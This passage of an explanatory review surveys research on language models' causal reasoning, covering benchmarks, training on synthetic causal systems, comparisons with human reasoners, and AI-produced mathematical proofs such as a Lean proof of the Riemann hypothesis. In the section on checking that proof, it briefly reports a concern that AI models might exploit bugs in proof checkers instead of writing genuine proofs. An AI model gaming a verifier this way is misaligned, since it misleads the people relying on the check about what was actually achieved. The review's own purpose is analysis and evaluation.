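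Some failures on new interventions came from ambiguous data, since more than one set of rules can fit a limited number of results. Even the search program, which fitted 98% of the problems with a known order, predicted every new result in only 60% of them. Batzoglou therefore added data until several kinds of search could find no alternative that fitted. In this version, whenever a model's rules fitted all the data in the prompt, they also predicted every new result. Problems with hidden order were still harder than the same problems with the order given, so ambiguity did not cause the extra difficulty.

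### Which drops come from length, nesting or wording?

These tests rarely change only one thing, but some of their comparisons come close.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| MDC-Bench, short to long chains (Claude, reasoning task) | −4 points | Length |
| MDC-Bench, single to compound decisions (Claude) | −16 points | Combining actions, and unstated sizes |
| METER, causal discovery to counterfactual (Gemini 3 Pro) | −20 points | Reasoning from a hypothetical change |
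| ReplaySCM, hidden order to hidden order and roots (GPT-5.4) | −54 points | Having to discover the structure |
| CounterBench, *The Illusion of What If* to the retest (GPT-5.5) | −33 points | Wording or another difference in set-up |

The multiple-choice questions in MDC-Bench let a model jump from the first event to a plausible ending. But the long proofs in the Prolog test showed that length matters more than the first row suggests when a model can't skip steps.

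Nesting has the least evidence. CounterBench is the only one of these benchmarks with a separate category for nested counterfactuals, and models did worse on another category. Compound decisions resemble nesting because one action can change what another achieves, but they also require a choice between combinations of actions. To isolate the effect of a blocker, researchers could write pairs of stories with the same number of events and the same invented names. One story would have only ordinary links, and the other would have a blocker that an earlier event removes. Both stories would need to rule out unmentioned causes, because the cautious reader's answers are wrong in exactly the stories where an effect depends on something not happening.

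## Can training on artificial causal systems extend the range?

Models may do badly on unusual causal questions because of how they work, or because they have had little practice. Ordinary text rarely contains a full description of a causal system along with a calculation of what would happen if one part changed. A program can generate any number of such exercises with correct answers, so researchers can test whether practice helps. Models usually improve a great deal, which is evidence against a fixed limit at the model sizes tested so far. It is harder to tell whether they have learned to reason about causes or have learned patterns specific to the program that generated the exercises.

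### Learning a rule from short chains

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on many examples of a single rule, a method they call axiomatic training. Their main rule was transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. One training example reads "Mhb causes iqB. iqB causes G. Does G cause iqB?: No". They assumed that effects never happen to cancel out, so the answer is yes exactly when a path of causal arrows leads from the first variable in the question to the second.

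Researchers trained a transformer with 67 million parameters from scratch on about 175,000 examples. The causal chains in these examples had three to six variables, with random names of one to three characters. One training set contained only forward chains, in which each sentence starts with the variable that ended the previous one. The mixed sets also had chains with some links reversed, such as "X causes Y. Z causes Y."

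The table compares GPT-4 with three of the trained models, which differ in their training set and in whether they had a rotary encoding, one way to represent each token's position in the text. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Forward chains only, no encoding | Mixed chains, no encoding | Mixed chains, rotary encoding | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 87% | 66% | 78% | 89% |
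| Some links reversed, 15 variables | 53% | 73% | 71% | 86% |
| All links reversed, 6 variables | 13% | 91% | 98% | 92% |
| Forward chain, 9 variables with long names | 93% | 69% | 48% | 100% |

The model trained only on forward chains did well on chains more than twice as long as any it had seen, but scored far below chance when every link was reversed. It had probably learned to answer by the order in which the variables were mentioned. This rule works for forward chains of any length because the cause always comes first. In a fully reversed chain of six variables, it gives the right answer for only one of the 15 pairs, or 7%. With three variables, it is right for one pair in three, and the model scored 41%. Its success on longer chains therefore doesn't show that it had learned transitivity.

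Adding reversed links to the training data fixed the problem. Vashishtha and colleagues describe fully reversed chains as absent from training, but they also report that one of the mixed training sets contained about 12,000 of them. The high scores for that set therefore don't show that the models could handle a direction absent from their training data.

The mixed models had other weaknesses. With names of eight to ten characters, the rotary version's accuracy fell to chance even on chains of three variables, although name length is irrelevant to the rule. On branching graphs, the two mixed models in the table scored 82% and 88% with five variables but 64% and 68% with twelve.

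Training on transitivity also helped a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its F1 score on Corr2Cause, the benchmark of unnamed correlated variables, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. F1 penalises both missed and false "yes" answers, and a perfect score is 1. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%.

### Working back to a hidden value

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual problems in which the model must first infer missing information. Each problem is a short computer program with a known input x and a hidden number r.

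Suppose a program uses a hidden number r, returning x + r if r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. With x = 2 it returned 12. What would it have returned with x = 3? Adding would require r = 10, which isn't below 5, so the program must have multiplied. That makes r 6 and the answer 3 × 6 = 18. Working back to r is called abduction. If the question reveals r, the model only has to work out the result of changing x, which is called an intervention. Models as strong as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate when r was hidden.

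The researchers trained small Qwen models on programs with simple if-else conditions. Some models learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, and others were trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of program | 14% | 59% | 68% | 76% |
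| Longer, more nested conditions | 28% | 42% | 58% | 90% |
| Several hidden numbers | 18% | 23% | 36% | 42% |
| While loops, absent from this training | 3% | 2% | 8% | 74% |

Reinforcement learning also improved performance on maths word problems with a hidden quantity, such as a service fee, while imitation did not. This matches the earlier experiments on combining string functions. Imitation did better in one comparison, where the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 44% with imitation and 20% with reinforcement learning on the familiar kind of program.

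Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' plans and calculations separately. Models trained by reinforcement learning had the best plans on every test, but their calculations got worse on while loops and on programs with several hidden numbers. Models trained by imitation tended to abandon the method on unfamiliar programs and instead try every possible value or assume one. A model can therefore score only 8% even when its approach is sound.

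### Simulators that grow one variable at a time

Those programs came from a small set of templates. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, had language models write the causal systems instead, as Python programs that calculate the answer to any question about them. They built each system in small steps:

1. GPT-5 writes a program with one variable, a hidden input and a rule.
2. Working from a summary of the program, it plans one new variable and chooses its causes and effects.
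3. It writes the new rule and revises only the rules that the new variable affects.
4. An ordinary program checks that the result runs, has no causal loops and has the intended shape. If a check fails, GPT-5 tries again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system has ten variables.

The small steps matter because GPT-5 succeeded in only 50 of 100 attempts when asked to write a connected 20-variable system all at once.

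Some of the systems contain the kind of nesting described at the start. In one published question, the variable ZY can take a special value only if four other variables are all in the right state. The question forces one of the four, TU, to change. But another of them is already in the wrong state, so ZY is "nul" whether or not TU changes.

In the main experiments, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on systems with four-letter nonsense names. The model first attempted questions about two-variable systems. The researchers trained it on its correct solutions, then had the improved model attempt systems with four, then six, then eight variables. With the same number of questions, this worked better than training only on the smallest systems or only on the largest, much as graded training helped with silent search.

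The test used new systems with one to ten variables, and an answer had to give the value of every variable. This requirement makes it hard to guess correctly, but it also lets small errors add up, as they do over the steps of a long chain.

| Model | Invented words | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 15% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 29% |
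| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 61% |

The trained model came close to GPT-5.5 on invented words, and the two scored almost the same on counterfactuals alone, at 43% and 44%. But GPT-5.5's score is surprisingly low, given that the published examples only require stepping through a short program and that it got 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right. Astorga and colleagues did not control for differences in how the models ran, so GPT-5.5 may have had little room to reason or lost marks over the strict answer format. The gain from 15% to 39% is therefore more informative than the comparison with GPT-5.5.

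The larger Qwen2.5-7B also improved when it trained on systems it had written, about as much as when it trained on systems written by GPT-5. A model can therefore generate its own training material if a program computes the correct answers.

### Practising for a particular benchmark

The highest scores come from *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions about ten-variable graphs. The answers are causal effects to four decimal places, including direct and indirect effects like those in CLadder. After a short warm-up, the model scored 51% on a benchmark called CaLM. Further training by imitation raised this to 70%, and the best reinforcement learning method to 93.5%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's o3. Methods that learned from a fixed collection of good and bad answers reached only 52% and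 57%.

Chen and colleagues then altered the CaLM questions in several ways. The reinforcement learning column averages the results of their two methods, and R1 is the full-sized DeepSeek model without this training.

| Questions | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Reworded | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Without the name of the quantity to calculate | 40% | 90% | 38% |
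| Only cases that require adjusting for a common cause | 54% | 84% | 41% |
| With two irrelevant facts added | 66% | 90% | – |
| With two necessary facts removed | 54% | 82% | – |

The last row is especially useful because the correct response was that the question didn't give enough information to answer it, so a model that always applied a formula to the numbers it found would answer incorrectly.

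However, the researchers generated their training questions by copying CaLM's method, and the answer key seems wrong in the one full example they print. In that example, an outcome has a 44% chance when traffic congestion is low and a 5% chance when it is high. The question is whether, for those with low congestion, the outcome would have been *more* likely if congestion had been high. The natural answer is no, but the answer key gives "yes" because 44% minus 5% is positive.

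A model that reasons correctly would lose marks on such a question, but a trained model can learn the answer key's convention. This could explain why o3 scored 84% on average treatment effects but only 30% on questions of this type, while the best trained model scored 90% on them. R1 also did better on the reworded questions than on the originals, so the original wording may have caused some of its errors. The gap between 93.5% and 55% therefore overstates the difference in causal reasoning.

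### Did the models learn a method or the generator?

A random forest scored 87% on CLadder by learning patterns in how the benchmark's questions were generated, and a language model could do the same with any of these training sets. If it learned only those patterns, its gains should disappear on causal systems from other sources, whereas gains from a fully general method should carry over almost intact.

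In CauSim, the trained model gained 24 percentage points on systems described in invented words and 13 on systems described in medical terms, so about half of the improvement carried over to a new subject. All the untrained models did better on the medical systems than on the invented ones, but the trained model did worse on the medical ones, so part of what it learned was evidently specific to its training material. GPT-5 wrote both sets, so the medical test doesn't measure transfer to systems from a different generator.

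Switching from code to prose is a better test, because a shortcut based on a program's layout wouldn't work in a paragraph. On medical systems with five variables described in ordinary sentences, the model scored 7.5% before training and 27% after training on nonsense code. Training on nonsense prose instead gave only 17%, and training on code followed by prose gave 39.5%. The model seems to have learned something about tracing effects that doesn't depend on the format.

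The hardest test uses causal systems that other people built. On three published Bayesian networks, training raised accuracy from 4% to 15.5% (Asia), from 6.5% to 11.5% (Cancer) and from 1% to 5.5% (Survey). On systems made from school maths problems, counterfactual accuracy rose from 23% to 36%, but accuracy on interventions rose only from 14% to 16%. The model can't have made these gains only by learning the training generator's patterns, but it still failed most of the questions.

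Astorga and colleagues also tried two much simpler generators, in which every variable combined its causes by the same logical rule. Following effects through these systems takes the same basic steps as in GPT-5's more varied ones, yet average counterfactual accuracy on the outside tests rose only from 10.8% to 11.2% with one rule and 12.0% with the other. GPT-5's systems raised it to 18.2%. Most of the difference came from the Asia network, which had only 100 questions, but the result suggests that the variety of rules matters as well as practice with the steps. The axiomatic training results also suggest this, since a few reversed links helped the model judge causal direction more than any number of forward chains did.

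Astorga and colleagues accept that better answers don't prove that a model represents causal mechanisms internally, and that a model can learn only from the kinds of system its generator produces. None of these studies withheld one kind of causal structure from an otherwise varied training set. CauSim's training systems had the same three shapes as its main test systems, and its generator can produce rules in which one variable switches off another's influence. A model that answers questions about such systems correctly may be handling a new example of a structure it has practised, which wouldn't be enough to refute the strong claim about what models can't do.

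## How well do models explain unfamiliar causal chains, and how do people compare?

A program can check a model's answer when it is the value of a variable, but explanations in ordinary language are harder to grade because several quite different answers can be good. Researchers have tried grading whole explanations, asking models to fill in steps that a speaker left out, and testing whether models can follow the causes in a story. People make mistakes on these tasks too, so a model's score means little without a human score to compare it with.

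### Grading answers to "what if" questions

*The Illusion of What If* introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The researchers gathered 611 candidates from websites including xkcd's *What If* and the forum AlternateHistory, and rejected 64% of them. Of the questions they kept, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two.

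Scoring an answer takes four steps:

1. The model being tested writes its answer as ordinary prose.
2. GPT-5.4 splits the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the answer connects one claim to another.
3. For each causal arrow, GPT-5.4 decides whether the answer explicitly states that link. The process score is the percentage of arrows that pass.
4. GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The rubric score is the average mark, converted to a percentage.

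The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Four smaller models scored between 41 and 44. All six models in the table did better on science and technology than on history and society.

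The researchers also labelled what went wrong in answers with a final score below 60. The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, meaning an unsupported link or a missing step. It affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60–70% of the other models'. Drift from the premise, such as slipping back into assumptions that hold only in the real world, affected 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the others'. The chain broke into disconnected fragments in 37–55% of weak answers, depending on the model.

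### What does a score of 64.6 mean?

The process score measures whether an answer states a link, not whether the link is true, so a clearly stated false link would pass, although the rubric score might suffer. A sound explanation that leaves an obvious step unstated can lose marks, because the judge's instructions are to reject a link by default.

The method also has trouble separating bad reasoning from bad parsing. GPT-5.4 both draws the graph and judges it, and its instructions allow it to draw an arrow only for a link it finds in the answer. Every arrow it rejects is therefore one it had earlier found there. People who audited a sample of the graphs accepted 89–92% of the arrows, whereas the judge accepted only 54–66% of the causal ones. Many of the causal gaps may be links that the answer implied without spelling out. Still, the process score had a correlation of 0.81 with scores given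 by people, compared with 0.92 between people.

How a model words its answer seems to affect its score a good deal. When GPT-5.5 was given a prompt setting out the steps of a causal analysis, its process score rose by 11 points on history and society but fell by 9 on science and technology. It seems more likely that the prompt changed how explicitly the model stated its causal links than that it made the model's reasoning so much better in one field and worse in the other.

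A GPT model grading answers might also favour those from another GPT model, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader. It ranked all six models in the same order and gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.1. Simple favouritism therefore doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead.

Another weakness of the rubric is that it can penalize answers for omitting things the model was never told to include. One question asked what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. The model predicted a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's rights after the war, and gave reasons for both. Its answer received 5 out of 10. The lowest mark, a 3, was for not explaining what earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. The answer also lost marks for not mentioning Soviet women pilots. The question didn't ask for either,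 and the model never saw the rubric.

Nobody scored human answers, so we can't tell whether 64.6 is poor or excellent. The questions came from public websites, where people had often discussed them at length, so they may not have been new to the models. The benchmark tests whether a model can sustain a long explanation, but it provides little evidence about causal chains absent from the training data.

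### Filling in the missing steps

People usually leave out most of a causal chain when they speak. Someone who says that climate change causes flooding expects listeners to infer the step in between, heavier rain. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can supply such steps. They took 276 cause-and-effect pairs from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X, and asked nine models to list every chain that could connect each pair. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, produced over 16,000 chains, and most models averaged four or five links per chain.

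The researchers then asked each model about its own links, one at a time and out of context:

- **Does A cause B?** The models usually said yes, in agreement with the chains they had written.
- **Does B cause A?** The models still said yes about half the time.
- **Is B caused by A?** This means the same as the first question. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement between the two wordings was 0.09–0.24. For the reversed links, it rose to 0.25–0.51.

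Allein and colleagues concluded that the models' judgments came mainly from association rather than causal reasoning. Yet when they showed people 36 of o1's chains, most raters judged 27 causally intact and 24 coherent.

Both findings can be true. Articles about climate change are full of chains that run from emissions through warming to floods or crop failure, so a model can reproduce the steps in the right order without checking the direction of each link. When asked about two events on their own, it may accept either one as the cause of the other because they are strongly associated. If this is how the models work, their fluency about climate is a poor guide to how well they would explain a chain whose order they can't copy.

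Each finding is also weaker than it looks. Allein and colleagues point out that some reversed links are true. For example, pollution damages trees, but losing trees can also cause soil erosion that pollutes rivers. A perfect reasoner would therefore say yes to some reversed questions, and nobody worked out how many. The effect of switching between active and passive voice is better evidence of unreliable judgment, because the two sentences mean the same thing.

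The human raters were ten master's and doctoral students in communication, four of whom judged each chain. Their agreement was barely above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for whether a chain was intact and 0.04 for whether it was coherent. If each rater had approved three-quarters of the chains at random, at least three of the four would have approved about 27 of the 36, the same number that the students judged intact. The ratings suggest that the students found most chains acceptable, but not that they could tell good chains from bad. For example, two of four raters accepted a chain that went from rich countries to industrialisation and back to rich countries before it reached climate change.

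Expert annotations would provide a firmer standard. In *ClimateCause*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues later had experts mark the causal relations in climate reports, including implicit and nested ones.

### Following causes through a story

In the climate study, the models could draw on knowledge from their training. A story can instead describe a causal chain that contradicts that knowledge, which makes it easier to see whether a model is following the text. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small version of Llama 3.1.

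In one study, a language model turned chains of 4 to 20 events into stories, writing a sentence for each link. The test question was whether one event in a story had caused another, directly or indirectly. Three graduate students who saw only the stories recovered the correct order of causes in over 98% of 150 samples, so the stories were clear enough for people.

GPT-4o did very well when a story told events in causal order, but worse when it told them backwards. One backwards story starts with a charity fundraiser, then describes the successful wine tasting that made it possible, and then the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. The model tended to treat whichever event came first in the text as the cause. Its accuracy fell as the backwards stories got longer.

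It also had trouble with stories that conflicted with its knowledge. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, which unexpectedly makes her happier. The story implies that the job led to her happiness, but a model that relies on general knowledge would deny it. Forks, where one event has several effects, and colliders, where several events share an effect, lowered accuracy much less than either of these problems.

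Yamin and colleagues repeated the tests with chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims found on the web. A model wrote the sentences in some stories, and others used sentences from web pages.

| Type of story | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, fits stored knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflicts with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
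| Sentences from the web, fits stored knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first listed all the events in causal order, and the researchers then read the answer off the list automatically. This almost eliminated the effect of the conflict. It also solved the problem with backwards stories, but the improvement vanished when GPT-4o had to answer the question itself, given both its own list and the story. The model could evidently extract the chain from the text but failed to use it to answer the question.

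Part of the gap in the table may come from the assumption, made when reading the answer off a list, that each event causes every later one. One chain ran from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices, and a careful reader could accept each link but doubt that the erosion noticeably affected prices. This objection doesn't apply to the backwards stories, which keep the same events and links and change only the order of telling.

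*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026) also found that models have trouble identifying causes in real texts. On academic writing, the best model had an average F1 score of only 0.535 out of 1. Part of the shortfall may reflect disagreement about which causal relations a long text describes. The test didn't compare the same story told forwards and backwards, so it doesn't show whether newer models still rely on the order in which events are told.

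### How well do people explain causes?

People often overestimate how well they can explain things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step account of how each device works. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The students who rated the climate chains may have had a similar illusion, since they were confident they could write good chains but barely agreed on which chains were good.

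People also make systematic mistakes about chains. In the bakery example, rain floods a road and the flood delays a flour delivery. If rain affects the delivery only through the flood, then once we know the road has flooded, the delivery is equally likely to be late whether rain or a burst pipe caused the flood. People often let the earlier cause influence their judgment anyway, according to research that Allein and colleagues cite. Allein and colleagues also cite a finding that people perceive a causal relation as stronger when it is presented as a chain, even though spelling out the steps between rain and a closed bakery doesn't make rain any more likely to close it. A model's detailed explanation may therefore persuade readers more than it should.

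Yamin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dettki and colleagues, which found that GPT-4o reasons much as people do about a simple causal structure, in which a single sentence describes two causes of the same effect.

Whether people or models score higher also depends on which people are tested. The graduate students who did well on CLadder had training in the subject, and the people who did well on CounterBench had been through a calibration step. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants, who completed short everyday scenes, did worse than some models. Comparing models with trained people is a reasonable way to find out whether a task can be done at all, but an untrained group is the fairer comparison for judging whether models reason worse than people do.

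### Finding a causal rule by experiment

All of these tests supplied the evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) instead let people and models run their own experiments. They adapted the blicket detector, a well-known task from child psychology, and called the special objects "nexioms" so that participants would have fewer expectations about them.

Participants have four objects and a machine that switches on when the right objects, called nexioms, are on it. Under the "any" rule, one nexiom is enough, while the "all" rule requires every nexiom to be present. Participants try as many combinations as they like, then say which objects are nexioms and which rule the machine follows. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there are 32 possible answers.

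Earlier studies found that adults do badly on "all" rules, while preschool children readily infer them when the evidence supports them. But the adults in those studies only watched a fixed series of tests. Samiei and colleagues let 102 adults choose their own tests and gave six models the same task. The table shows how often the adults and each model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
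|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The "all" rule is harder because the obvious approach, testing each object alone, reveals less. Suppose objects A and B are nexioms and C and D are not. With an "any" rule, the machine switches on for A and B but not for C or D, so these four tests identify the nexioms. With an "all" rule, the machine stays off in all four tests, and the nexioms could still be any of the 11 groups of two or more objects. A better approach is to start with all four objects and leave out one at a time. The machine then stays off without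 A or without B but runs without C or without D, so four tests are again enough to identify the nexioms.

Most adults took longer than that, averaging 6.4 tests for "any" rules and 9.6 for "all" rules. Those who solved an "all" rule averaged 11.2, which implies that those who failed gave up after about six. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful attempts.

The adults did better when they saw the outcomes of tests they had chosen. With an "all" rule, 69% of those who did so identified the right objects, compared with 45% of people who only watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of another participant's, and 12% of them identified the right objects.

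Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on "all" rules. But they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, while the other five models did worse than adults on "all" rules. The size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain because its 24 trials for each rule used only six arrangements of the nexioms, each repeated four times.

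### Do children do something that models don't?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley and one of the researchers on the nexiom study, has long argued that babies learn as scientists do, by running experiments and revising their beliefs. Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* describes this as her central insight. On this view, language models instead pass on knowledge that people have already gathered.

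*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) applied the same idea to LaMDA, an early Google model, after giving it tasks designed for children. Its worst results were on the causal reasoning tasks, including the blicket detector. The researchers suggested that finding a new causal structure requires seeking evidence and updating hypotheses, instead of assuming the structures people write about most.

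GPT-5 chose its own tests and usually found the less expected rule, which is evidence that a model trained mainly on text can do this. But the nexiom experiment included no children, so it can't show whether GPT-5 explores as well as they do. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that an earlier study found children with enough evidence to be equally good at "any" and "all" rules. Adults and most of the models in the nexiom experiment were not. Children may therefore still have an advantage over most models on this task, and GPT-5 may have closed the gap, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

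The experiment also left out much of what children do. The researchers gave each model a machine, four objects and a goal, whereas a child has to decide what is worth investigating. Psychologists have published blicket studies since 2000, so GPT-5 had probably read about similar machines under another name. The task also had only 32 possible answers. GPT-5.4 rarely found rules that fitted the data in ReplaySCM's hardest problems, although it couldn't choose its own experiments there.

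In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, present a harder version of the task. The machine's rule can change partway through, and nobody tells the model that this is possible. Alderete and colleagues argue that no AI system had yet shown it could widen its own set of possible explanations when none of them fitted.

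The researchers ran 1,085 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave it two kinds of help. One was a plan for testing single objects, then combinations, then reconsidering its hypotheses and verifying the result. The plan accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy. The other was a monitor that detected when a rule that had worked stopped working, then sent Claude a message that the rule appeared to have changed and that it should look for the cause. This helped Claude avoid settling on an outdated answer, but the people who wrote the monitor supplied the idea that rules might change.

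## What do new proofs, data analysis and fault diagnosis show?

Most of the tests so far leave some doubt about whether the answer, or something close to it, was in the model's training data. Unsolved problems remove most of that doubt. In 2026, AI models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including the most famous one, and computers could check many of the proofs line by line. Answers to causal questions about data or broken software can rarely be checked this way.

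### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that whenever this function equals zero at a complex number, the real part of that number is 1/2, except at the negative even numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

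*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a fixed bound throughout very long ranges of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above 1/2, the sum would break this bound somewhere, so no such zero exists.
3. The function is symmetric, so a zero with a real part below 1/2 would have a mirror image above it. All the remaining zeros must therefore lie exactly at 1/2.

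Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part, which uses a chain of operations called theta lifts. Each lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. For numbers of size x, the chain has about √x lifts, or about 1,000 when x is a million.

Claude suggested that length, according to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had decided which two ideas to combine and steered Claude towards the right setting for them, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work ran from early October to 16 November. Anthropic reports that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked earlier, producing a different new result about the zeta function instead. The proof is therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do when an expert chooses the direction than of what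 it can do alone.

### How mathematicians checked it

A Lean proof can still mislead if it proves the wrong statement or exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both within a day. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate programs confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the proof's 175,187 files used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

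The number of checkers matters more than it used to. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had just written a checker that was formally proved unable to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before any of them could fully explain why. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page draft guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hardest part to thirteen statements, and Rubinstein (2026) acknowledges in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic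 used Claude to cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of check.

### Results with less human help

Other new proofs involved much less guidance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's report that most of the results came from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the results solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many candidates.

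FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, is slightly different because its answers are known but kept private. The technology writer henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved the one problem in the hardest tier that no AI had solved before. It scored 97.6% on that tier. The test grades only final answers, so a single correct answer is weaker evidence than a proof, but a model can't score 97.6% on problems like these by guessing.

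### How often do models fail?

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many problems the model tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the cost and the amount of human guidance often go unreported.

OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The 372 results are about 9% of those, and the complete solutions are about 6%. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

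Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with no human help and a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, most with larger budgets. Including the original run, it solved five problems:

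| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

Luck explains only a little of this pattern. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it could solve, and never on the rest. Retrying raised the number of solved problems by three, but the model could not solve most problems at these budgets. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts, including failures, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

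These figures probably understate what the model can work out, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance problem was 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

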